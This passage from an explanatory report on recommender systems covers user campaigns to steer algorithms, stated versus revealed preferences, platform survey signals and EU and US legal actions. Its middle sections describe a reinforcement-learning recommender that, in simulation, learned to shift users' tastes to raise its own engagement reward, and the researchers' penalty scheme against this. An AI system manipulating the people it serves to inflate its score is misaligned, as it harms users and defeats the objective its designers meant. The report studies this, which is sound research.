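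The table also shows that patience matters most when the two options are close in value. The listener then loses little in each round, so they put up with it, but the losses can add up over years. If enough other people also want calm music, the listener may be able to steer the service without planning far ahead. These results are all theoretical and assume that the service already has a correct model of how each type of user behaves.

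### Boosting things for other people

Some users try to change what other people see. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors, whose work they think the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study when this works. In their survey of 100 people, 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

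In their model, the recommender can't learn every taste, so it summarises users' ratings as a few patterns and drops the weak ones. Suppose 100 people rate a bestseller 1 and a niche book 0, while four people do the reverse. In this simple case, a pattern's strength is the square root of the number of people in it, so the bestseller's is 10 and the niche book's is 2. A system that drops patterns weaker than 3 will recommend the bestseller to all 104 people.

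Suppose ten of the bestseller's fans rate the niche book 0.9, although they have no interest in it. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 3.3, so the system keeps that pattern and recommends the niche book to the four people who want it. The ten fans still get the bestseller because they rated it higher, so nobody is worse off. If the fans had rated the niche book above 1, the system would have recommended it to them too.

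Fedorova and colleagues show that the platform can gain from the campaign, even though the campaign is a protest against it. If the platform's payoff is the total value of the books it recommends, the payoff rises from 100 to 104. If the payoff is only engagement, defined as the sum of all ratings, it rises from 104 to 113. The second result follows directly from the definition, since the ten false ratings count as engagement. It also assumes that the helpers don't spend less time on other things. A real campaigner who watches a video for somebody else's benefit may watch one fewer for their own, in which case the platform's total might not change.

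Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign using data from Goodreads, a site where people record what they read. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, using the records of about 85,000 users. When readers wanted books by one of ten niche authors, the model at first recommended them between 7% and 58% of the time, depending on the author. The researchers then altered the training data as if 80% of readers of popular books had joined a campaign for these authors, and the figures rose to at least 90%. Overall accuracy hardly fell. However, each figure is based on only 10 to 26 readers, and no real campaign is likely to recruit 80% of readers of popular books. The researchers expect smaller campaigns to work too, but they didn't test any.

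A campaign like this helps the platform learn what the minority wants by giving it false information about the campaigners. Owners of fake accounts could use the same technique to promote whatever they wanted.

### Making people easier to please

In all these cases the users' tastes stay the same, even when users disguise them. A recommender that plans ahead may have an incentive to change them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system that maximises engagement over a long period can therefore gain by moving users towards those tastes. This can happen without anyone intending it, if the system learns that certain sequences of recommendations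 lead to more engagement later.

Suppose someone gets 5 units of enjoyment a day from documentaries and 2 from conspiracy videos. After ten days of only conspiracy videos, their tastes change, and they get 8 a day from conspiracy videos and 1 from documentaries. Over 100 days, a recommender that shows only documentaries produces a total of 500 units, while one that shows only conspiracy videos produces 10 × 2 + 90 × 8 = 740.

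All these numbers measure the user's own enjoyment, not viewing time or revenue. So even a platform that replaced engagement with a perfect measure of the user's reward would have a reason to change the user's tastes, because it can raise the score by altering the reward as well as by satisfying it. Better inference can make this easier. For example, if the user model behind Chen, Li and colleagues' news recommender learned that readers come to like a subject after a few articles, the recommender could learn to show them those articles to create that interest.

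A recommender that optimizes only for the next day would never start changing the user's tastes, because 2 is less than 5. In this example, changing them is worthwhile only over more than 20 days. But short-sighted systems can still change people by accident, and they lose the benefits of planning ahead. In Besbes and colleagues' model, planning ahead lets the platform find its niche fans, but it would also give the platform time to change what those fans like.

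### What has happened in simulations, and to real people

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* reports a simulation of a media feed in which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to make recommendations that changed its simulated users' tastes. According to Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), this happened because the simulated users grew more polarised when they saw opposing political views. The designers had built that tendency into the simulated users, and the algorithm learned to exploit it.

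Carroll and colleagues also used simulated users, whose tastes changed according to a model from earlier work. A reinforcement-learning recommender drove most users' tastes to the same place, and a short-sighted one did this less. When the researchers showed users random items instead, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

These simulations show that an algorithm can discover this strategy if people's tastes respond in the right way, but not whether real tastes respond strongly enough. There is some evidence that online content can affect people. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which changes to content affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences, and the tendency in the media simulation came from a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. But none of this shows that a working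 recommender has learned to change its users to improve its own results. Sparr says the thesis isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had yet to measure how often unwanted influence occurs in practice, although YouTube and Meta, among others, were already working on recommenders that plan ahead.

Measuring changes in users' tastes from logs would be difficult. Suppose someone used to click on 20% of the political posts they saw and now clicks on 50%. Their tastes may have changed, but they may also be trying to influence what the feed shows them, or there may be an election next week. Or they may have discovered something they would always have liked, as the BBC journalist did through Netflix and Spotify.

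Carroll and colleagues propose a way to predict changes in taste before a company launches a new recommender. They train a neural network on past sessions to estimate each user's current tastes, then simulate how those tastes would develop under the new system. In their simulation, the method worked almost as well as knowing the true rules by which tastes change. But it assumes a known and stable relationship between tastes and choices. With real data, it would count the jump from 20% to 50% as a change in taste, whatever the real cause.

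### Which preferences should count?

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle whether a change is good. A user whose tastes change has more than one considered judgement to offer. In the documentary example, the best policy depends on which of them counts:

| Preferences used to judge all 100 days | Documentaries throughout | Conspiracy videos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had on the first day | 500 | 200 |
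| Those the user has on each day | 500 | 740 |
| Those the user has on the last day | 500 | 800 |

Judging each day by the user's preferences on that day creates the incentive described above. Judging every day by the user's preferences on the last day makes it stronger, because the converted user approves of even the first ten days in retrospect. Any change will pass this second test if it makes people pleased enough with the result.

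Judging the feed by the user's first-day preferences removes the incentive, but it also makes no allowance for tastes that develop. The table's numbers would be the same if the recommender had spent those ten days introducing the user to opera. Someone who joined at 13 would always get a feed chosen for a 13-year-old's tastes. Carroll and colleagues call this standard "very crude" and suggest another, based on how people's preferences would have developed without the recommender. They approximate these "natural" changes by simulating a feed of random items.

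Either standard can serve as a warning system. Carroll and colleagues compare how much users value what they watch, given the tastes the recommender has produced, with how much they would have valued the same items under the safer tastes. If first-day preferences are the standard, the gap is 740 − 200 = 540 for conspiracy videos and zero for documentaries. A designer could subtract some multiple of this gap from the recommender's reward. In this example, any multiple above about 0.44 makes documentaries the better choice. In the researchers' simulation, the reinforcement-learning recommender scored 35% worse on their measure than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender they had penalised for shifting tastes.

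Random feeds aren't neutral, though. If most of what people upload is gossip, a random feed is mostly gossip, and the "natural" user is someone who has watched a lot of it. The penalty also applies to good changes. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They claim only that some changes seem unlikely to do much harm, not that they know which changes are good.

A designer could instead allow a change only if the user would approve of it both beforehand and afterwards. Judged by daily enjoyment scores alone, this rule would block the opera as well as the conspiracy videos, since the first-day user would rather watch documentaries. But people also care about which tastes they develop. Someone who signs up for an opera course accepts ten dull evenings in advance because they want to become a person who enjoys opera, while few people want to become conspiracy theorists.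 Enjoyment scores don't record that difference, so a recommender would have to ask users which tastes they want to develop.

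## What happens when feeds are ranked by what users say they value?

Researchers have asked users of several platforms which posts they want to see, and have usually compared the answers with how an algorithm had ranked the same posts. Asking people which tastes they would like to develop is harder, and few have ever told a recommender this.

### Rating a feed one tweet at a time

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. One question asked whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets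 like this one, with answers scored 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no".

The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it already reflects whom people chose to follow. The table compares the algorithm's feed with it, in standard deviations, which here measure how much users differ from one another:

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like these | +0.06 |
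| Wanting to see political tweets like these | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |

Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. It was a poor guide on politics, where the algorithm picked angrier tweets that users wanted less. The algorithm's tweets also made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness, which rose by 0.12.

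The researchers then built another feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest, out of roughly twenty. Compared with Twitter's feed, this one had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political sides. But nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so they made up a larger share of the hostility that remained. Tweets by political opponents also became rarer. The new feed didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's.

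Users had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead, hostility fell a great deal and readers didn't see more from their own side.

Nobody used any of these rebuilt feeds. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets to choose from for each feed, and Twitter had selected about half of those for engagement. A reader might welcome a polite tweet from a political opponent, but the twenty may not have included one. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

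### Quick choices and slow ones

People might engage with things they don't want because they react before they think. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether algorithms learn more unwanted bias from quick behaviour than from careful choices.

In one experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested their race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes, while others had five and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. Participants with 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 3.1 points for those with five. An algorithm trained on the 15-minute group's choices ranked own-group recommendations about one place higher than others, while one trained on the five-minute group's choices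 ranked them 2.7 places higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no statistically significant favouritism in their choices, with or without time pressure. Algorithms trained on those choices still ranked the men's own group higher, by 1.9 places without time pressure and 3.3 with it. Ranking can magnify tiny differences. If an algorithm predicts that people will choose 18.1% of otherwise identical films from one group and 18.0% from another, it will put every film from the first group above every film from the second.

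The researchers then asked 662 American Facebook users to share their screens and rate posts in their News Feed from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, Facebook placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than those by other friends. The difference was 1.11 places among 200 users in India, where the groups compared were Hindus and Muslims. The researchers detected no bias in "People You May Know", which suggests new friends. Users say they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

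For a smaller group of 104 Americans, the researchers also recorded recent behaviour:

| Posts | Share from the user's own racial group |
|---|---|
| The ten the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten Facebook showed | 50.5% |
| The last ten the user reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Facebook's selection lies between what these people said they wanted and what they did. They may have been hiding a preference for their own group, but when the researchers asked 50 participants to guess the study's purpose, none mentioned race. Agan and colleagues add that dishonest answers should have distorted the results for friend suggestions too. This argument is weakened by the fact that they asked users how familiar the suggested friends were, not how much they wanted to see them. The two algorithms also differ in more than how quickly people make the choices that train them.

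These results partly conflict with those from Twitter. Facebook users favoured their own race less in their stated preferences than in their behaviour, but Twitter users' stated preferences favoured their own political side more than the algorithm did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be deliberate as well as automatic. If so, giving people time to think won't remove it.

### Paying people to scroll less

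A person can want every post in their feed and still wish they spent less time on it. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied this with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), summarises the results.

For three weeks, some participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that scrolling is partly a habit.

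Other participants could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because people happy with how much they scrolled would have no reason to pay for help scrolling less.

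Combining these results with a model of habits and self-control, the researchers estimated that participants would use social media 48 minutes less per day, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A recommender that treats every minute as equally good evidence of value will therefore make much larger errors for some users than for others.

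Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while the benefit from individual platforms ranges from $50 billion to over $300 billion, so the experiment doesn't show that social media is worthless to people who overuse it. Cutting back modestly improved an overall measure of well-being but had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety separately. The experiment took place in 2020, before short videos became so common, and the researchers guided participants through setting their limits. A recommender also can't use the results to identify which posts make up the unwanted 48 minutes.

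### Feeds that people used for weeks

Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 American election, 2,000 users saw a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or one that ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower and constructive conversation higher. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, users who had the conversation-friendly feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those who had the engagement feed did.

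People in this study judged a whole feed after using it, unlike in the Twitter experiment, but the researchers decided what counted as good conversation. The result shows that users can prefer a feed that isn't built for engagement, but it doesn't show that asking users about posts would produce such a feed. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the result may not hold on other platforms.

Less hostile feeds don't seem to drive people away, at least at first. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment in which 1,256 X users saw their feeds reordered by how much partisan hostility the posts contained. The reordering affected users' negative emotions but had no statistically significant effect on their engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five ranking algorithms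 on Facebook, X and Reddit, and report less polarisation without a loss of engagement. Of the 17,095 people who installed their browser extension, 45% removed it within a week, so the findings describe people who were willing to keep it.

In long experiments, a feed may change the opinions that researchers later ask about, a problem from the previous section. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. If X had then asked those users which political posts they wanted, its algorithm would have influenced their answers.

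### What platforms have found

Platforms have run far more tests of this kind of ranking than academics have, but publish few of them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms and adds public and leaked evidence.

Five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items. YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video and trains a model to predict how other viewers would answer. Facebook has asked whether a post was worth the user's time, and Instagram whether a video was entertaining or funny. The predicted survey answers are added to the ranking score, along with predicted clicks and likes. X's published list of fifteen predicted actions includes no survey answers, although tapping "not interested" is also a stated judgement.

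The predictions aren't very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, about 64% of the posts in the top tenth of predictions would get a better-than-median rating from the user, compared with 50% of posts picked at random. Predictions this weak could still noticeably improve a feed of hundreds of posts, even though they are a poor guide to any one post.

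Several tests suggest that serving users better can cost a platform engagement at first and pay off later:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds viewing time to a system that had maximised clicks | Fewer clicks | More users stay |
| YouTube marks down "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Viewing time down 0.5% after three weeks | Viewing time higher than without the change after three months |
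| Facebook removes some quality scores from the ranking for a random group | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity after two years |

Platforms usually test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. On that schedule, YouTube would have seen viewing time fall and might have dropped a change that later increased it.

However, none of these three changes used survey answers. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this association. There is better evidence that using survey predictions in ranking changes what people see. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

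Users' overall satisfaction is much harder to change. Facebook's move to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. A better feed may have little effect on how people feel about Facebook as a whole, or the surveys may be too crude to detect a change.

### Asking in ordinary language

Survey questions let users comment only on what the platform thinks to ask about. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people make requests in their own words, such as asking for respectful posts by people who disagree with them. Their system adds a term to the usual weighted sum:

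score = usual score + w × v(user, item, request),

where v estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given the request, and w sets how much the request counts.

A language model could estimate v by comparing the request with every item, but a platform with a billion items would need a billion comparisons for each request. CTRL-Rec instead uses language models in advance to train two faster models. The researchers had one language model invent requests for films and another score how well randomly chosen films matched them, then trained the faster models on 220,000 of these examples. One of the faster models turns a user's request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v.

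For example, a request for slow films about the sea might become the list (0.9, 0.2). If a drama about fishermen is (0.8, 0.1) and a car-chase film is (0.1, 0.9), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the drama a score of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the car-chase film 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27. The platform can calculate the films' lists in advance, so a new request requires only one new list. This makes the method fast enough to retrieve the initial candidates from the full catalogue. Systems that only reorder a feed can't help if nothing in it matches the request.

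The researchers tested CTRL-Rec with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests:

| Measure | Filters only | With written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
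| Films the user had already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Films the user marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

All these differences except the last are statistically significant. The CTRL-Rec paper concludes that the method doesn't reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily have missed a moderate drop. Letterboxd users also know a lot about films and are used to describing what they like.

The study provides little evidence about how to balance requests against engagement, because participants tested a system that ranked films mostly by their requests. The researchers combined each film's positions in two rankings, one by request and one by engagement, and set w, the weight on the request ranking, at 0.995. If the remaining 0.005 went to engagement, a film one place higher than another in the request ranking would still come out ahead unless it was at least 199 places lower in the engagement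 ranking.

### Reasons to distrust the answers

Few people tell platforms what they want unless asked. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use the ranking controls. A Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. The people who do give feedback may differ from other users, and some report or block posts to limit what other people see.

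Random surveys avoid much of this problem because the platform decides whom to ask. Agan and colleagues also propose that a platform could use a small number of answers to learn which kinds of post attract more clicks than their ratings would justify. It could then rank those kinds of post lower for all users, including those who never answered a survey. For example, it could lower the ranking of celebrity gossip if people click on it far more than they say they want it. This correction would work less well if some of the users who never answered do love gossip.

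Survey answers also depend on the question. Workshop participants had found that people respond differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A platform can therefore try questions until one supports what it already wanted to do, so the company still chooses the objective when it uses surveys.

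People may also answer as the person they would like to be. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman found this among customers of Quickflix, the DVD rental service mentioned earlier, who kept documentaries longer than action films before returning them. Pressing "Interested" in an eight-minute test is much like adding a worthy film to a rental queue. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they wanted quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. Their answers also reflected concerns about what other people should see, which is a different question from what would be good for the young adults themselves.

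This objection applies more to plans than to judgements that people make afterwards. Someone who has just watched a documentary can say whether it was worth the time, whatever they had hoped beforehand. Aspirations can also be sincere, as with the participants who set limits on their phones and were still using less social media 12 weeks later. As in the earlier example of the popular science show, a recommender can act on such wishes without filling the feed with documentaries that nobody will watch.

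The most worrying objection is that people may ask for one-sided feeds, as the Twitter results suggest. But asking about one tweet at a time may exaggerate this preference. Someone could reject four hostile tweets from the other party and still want a tenth of their feed to come from people they disagree with. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* considered the diversity and balance of the whole feed as well as individual posts. CTRL-Rec can't yet handle requests about the feed's overall mix, such as an even split between two types of recommendation.

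Some people will want a one-sided feed even after thinking it over. For them, ranking by stated preference would serve user value as defined here, so any objection would have to be based on the interests of other people.

### Are platforms misreading users or ignoring them?

None of this research observes a company's intentions directly, but some of it helps to separate the inference gap from the interest gap.

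The Facebook results point mainly to an inference gap. Facebook presumably wants to make money from both News Feed and "People You May Know", yet the researchers found bias only in News Feed, which learns from quicker behaviour. Facebook may benefit from the extra clicks that the bias attracts, but the results provide no evidence that it set out to favour friends of the user's own race.

YouTube had a different problem with tabloid-style videos. In a short test, the videos seemed popular with viewers and good for the company, but they reduced viewing time in the long run. The company had misread its own interest, so it could gain by correcting the mistake.

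Twitter had more reason not to serve its users' preferences. People wanted the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more than the chronological ones, and wanted its political tweets less. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. A company that earns money from advertising would have a strong incentive to keep the algorithm even if it knew both results. An interest gap would arise this way, though the figures don't show what Twitter's managers knew or why they kept the algorithm.

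In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook's rules allow, even when they later say they don't like it. Facebook therefore knew about the problem and could no longer blame a misunderstanding if it kept rewarding that engagement. In 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

X is the hardest case to classify. The comparison of 715 users' values with their feeds, described at the start, comes from Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the accounts people followed posted things that fitted their values. The clash between users' values and their feeds came mainly from replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions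 but seemed to influence the algorithm heavily. Some people, especially Democrats, replied to posts that offended their values, and X showed them more such posts.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company had known angry replies were having this effect. He said X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", and that this had cut such content by an order of magnitude. X hasn't published data to support the claimed reduction, and its August 2026 weights gave replies between people who follow each other 15 points more than other replies, not 15 times as much. The researchers collected their data in late 2024, well before the change, and Bier didn't say whether the company knew about the problem then.

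## Who decides whose reward counts?

A company that knows what its users value must still decide what to do about it. It chooses what its recommender predicts, how much weight each prediction gets, and which test results justify keeping a change. The last choice can cancel out the other two. Suppose the operator in the two-clip example sets κ at 4, so that clip B, which most users judge worth their time, replaces clip A. Average viewing time then falls from 3 minutes to 2. If managers keep only changes that increase viewing time, they will reject this one, and users will go on seeing clip A.

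Meta had evidence on both sides of the trade-off between reducing problematic use and maintaining time spent. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the ruling in the state's lawsuit against the company, cites a 2022 internal presentation reporting that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A 2020 presentation had a diagram with arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Meta still had to decide how much of that time it would give up to reduce the share of teenagers showing such behaviour.

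Operators also decide who goes without a safeguard while they test it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Control groups are the best way to find out whether a safeguard works, but the company alone decided how large this one was and which safeguards its members would go without.

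Some people would let companies that compete for users decide whose reward counts. Others want the law to limit what the companies can decide, or want users to decide, either directly or through software that acts for them.

### Companies that compete for users

The case for letting companies choose the objective is that nobody has to use Instagram or TikTok. If a feed wastes people's time, they can switch to a better one, and rival services can try different objectives without any official having to know in advance which is best. Adults can also decide for themselves whether they want an exciting feed or a worthy one.

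Competition narrows the gap between users' and platforms' interests for harms that users notice and can escape by leaving. It also gives companies a reason to correct misreadings that drive users away, as YouTube did with tabloid-style videos. But leaving is hard when a person's friends or customers are all on one service. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, add that size helps platforms stay ahead. More users produce more behavioural data, which improves the recommendations, which attract more users.

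Competition can even punish a company for restraint. In an invented example, a teenager spends an hour a day on each of two apps, and both apps play the next video automatically:

| Which apps use autoplay | Minutes on app A | Minutes on app B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Only B | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| Only A | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Neither | 52 | 52 | 104 |

Each company gets more viewing time by keeping autoplay, whatever the other does. If company A alone drops it, A loses 15 minutes and the teenager gets back only 5, because company B takes the other 10. If a rule made both companies drop autoplay, the teenager would get back 16 minutes and each company would lose 8. Even a company that would like to drop autoplay therefore has a reason to wait for a law.

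### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders mostly without specifying what they should maximise. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them from the feed. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (analysing people's personal data to predict things such as their interests).

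A platform could comply with Article 27 by disclosing that it ranks mainly by expected viewing time, and then carry on doing so. Article 38 lets users escape a system that misreads or exploits their behaviour, but the alternative may be a simple chronological feed, which doesn't try to work out what they value. (In the Twitter experiment described earlier, users liked the chronological feed slightly less overall, though they preferred its political tweets.)

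The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, challenged the objective more directly in November 2026. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the feed's "rabbit hole" effect, in which TikTok recommends more of a type of video the more a user interacts with it. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and take effective measures against them.

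Martin reports that officials deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. A single clip of what someone eats in a day may be harmless, but the officials think that hundreds in a row can damage people's well-being. A recommender that scores each video separately won't account for this cumulative effect. If diet videos score 3 for some user and everything else scores 2, the system will show only diet videos. If it subtracts 0.1 for every diet video the user has already seen that day, other videos will start to score higher after about ten. TikTok has its own techniques for spreading out similar videos, but the Commission judged them ineffective.

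The Commission's account includes both gaps. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the full press release, which states that TikTok's system treats repeated viewing of possibly triggering videos as "positive signs of interest". That would be an inference gap. An official also told reporters that the case addressed a business model built on engagement, which suggests an interest gap. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. This could narrow both gaps, because TikTok would have better evidence of what people value and less freedom to pursue viewing time for its own sake.

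Following users' explicit wishes won't always protect them, though. Someone with an eating disorder may ask for diet videos, and TikTok then can't both grant the request and keep that person from being drawn into watching more and more of them. The Commission would have to decide which matters more.

The findings aren't final, and TikTok can contest them. If it loses, it faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. It has already rejected earlier findings on infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender, published in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). Lexology's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings* quotes the company's response and a lawyer, Edward Taelman, who said the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app.

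Taelman's remark points to the objection that it is paternalistic for officials to make an app duller if adults enjoy it. This objection is strong against a ban on a feature that people knowingly enjoy, but weaker against a rule that makes a company follow its users' own instructions. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set limits on their own use without being paid to, so some users would welcome an app that was easier to stop using.

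The Commission has proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" may matter a great deal, because an operator with κ at 1 in the two-clip example doesn't rely solely on viewing time but still ranks clip A first. To change that order, the law would have to address how much the other signals count.

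### What American courts have ordered and refused

In the New Mexico case, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times by failing to accurately disclose risks to young users, and set a penalty of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court then heard the state's claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers a factory polluting its neighbourhood. In August he ruled that the platforms create a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers.

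The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment. For users under 18, Meta must also stop most push notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and limit use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

The judge refused to order any change to the design of Meta's algorithms. The state's requests were "vague and aspirational", he wrote, and granting them would be like putting a factory into receivership to reduce its pollution. They would also probably have violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post. He declined to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll for similar reasons, and because restricting Meta but not its rivals could have damaged its business. The court thus found that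 optimising for engagement had caused the harm, but let Meta continue to do it within the maximum of three hours a day that a teenager in New Mexico may get.

The money could affect the objective indirectly. The fund equals about $2,900 for each of the roughly 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico who used Instagram monthly in March 2024. A company that expected to pay similar sums elsewhere would have a financial reason to give users' welfare more weight. But a payment for past harm creates that incentive only if the company expects further harm to lead to further payments. According to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, the new safeguards apply only to children in that state and have no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

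More such cases may reach trial. In a large group of lawsuits over social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 can give Meta a defence against liability but doesn't make it immune from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*).

California has gone further than the New Mexico court would. Its law forbids companies from using algorithms to recommend posts to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). The judge refused again later that month (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm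 Law*). Google, Meta and TikTok have appealed. In October the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the Ninth Circuit that such feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

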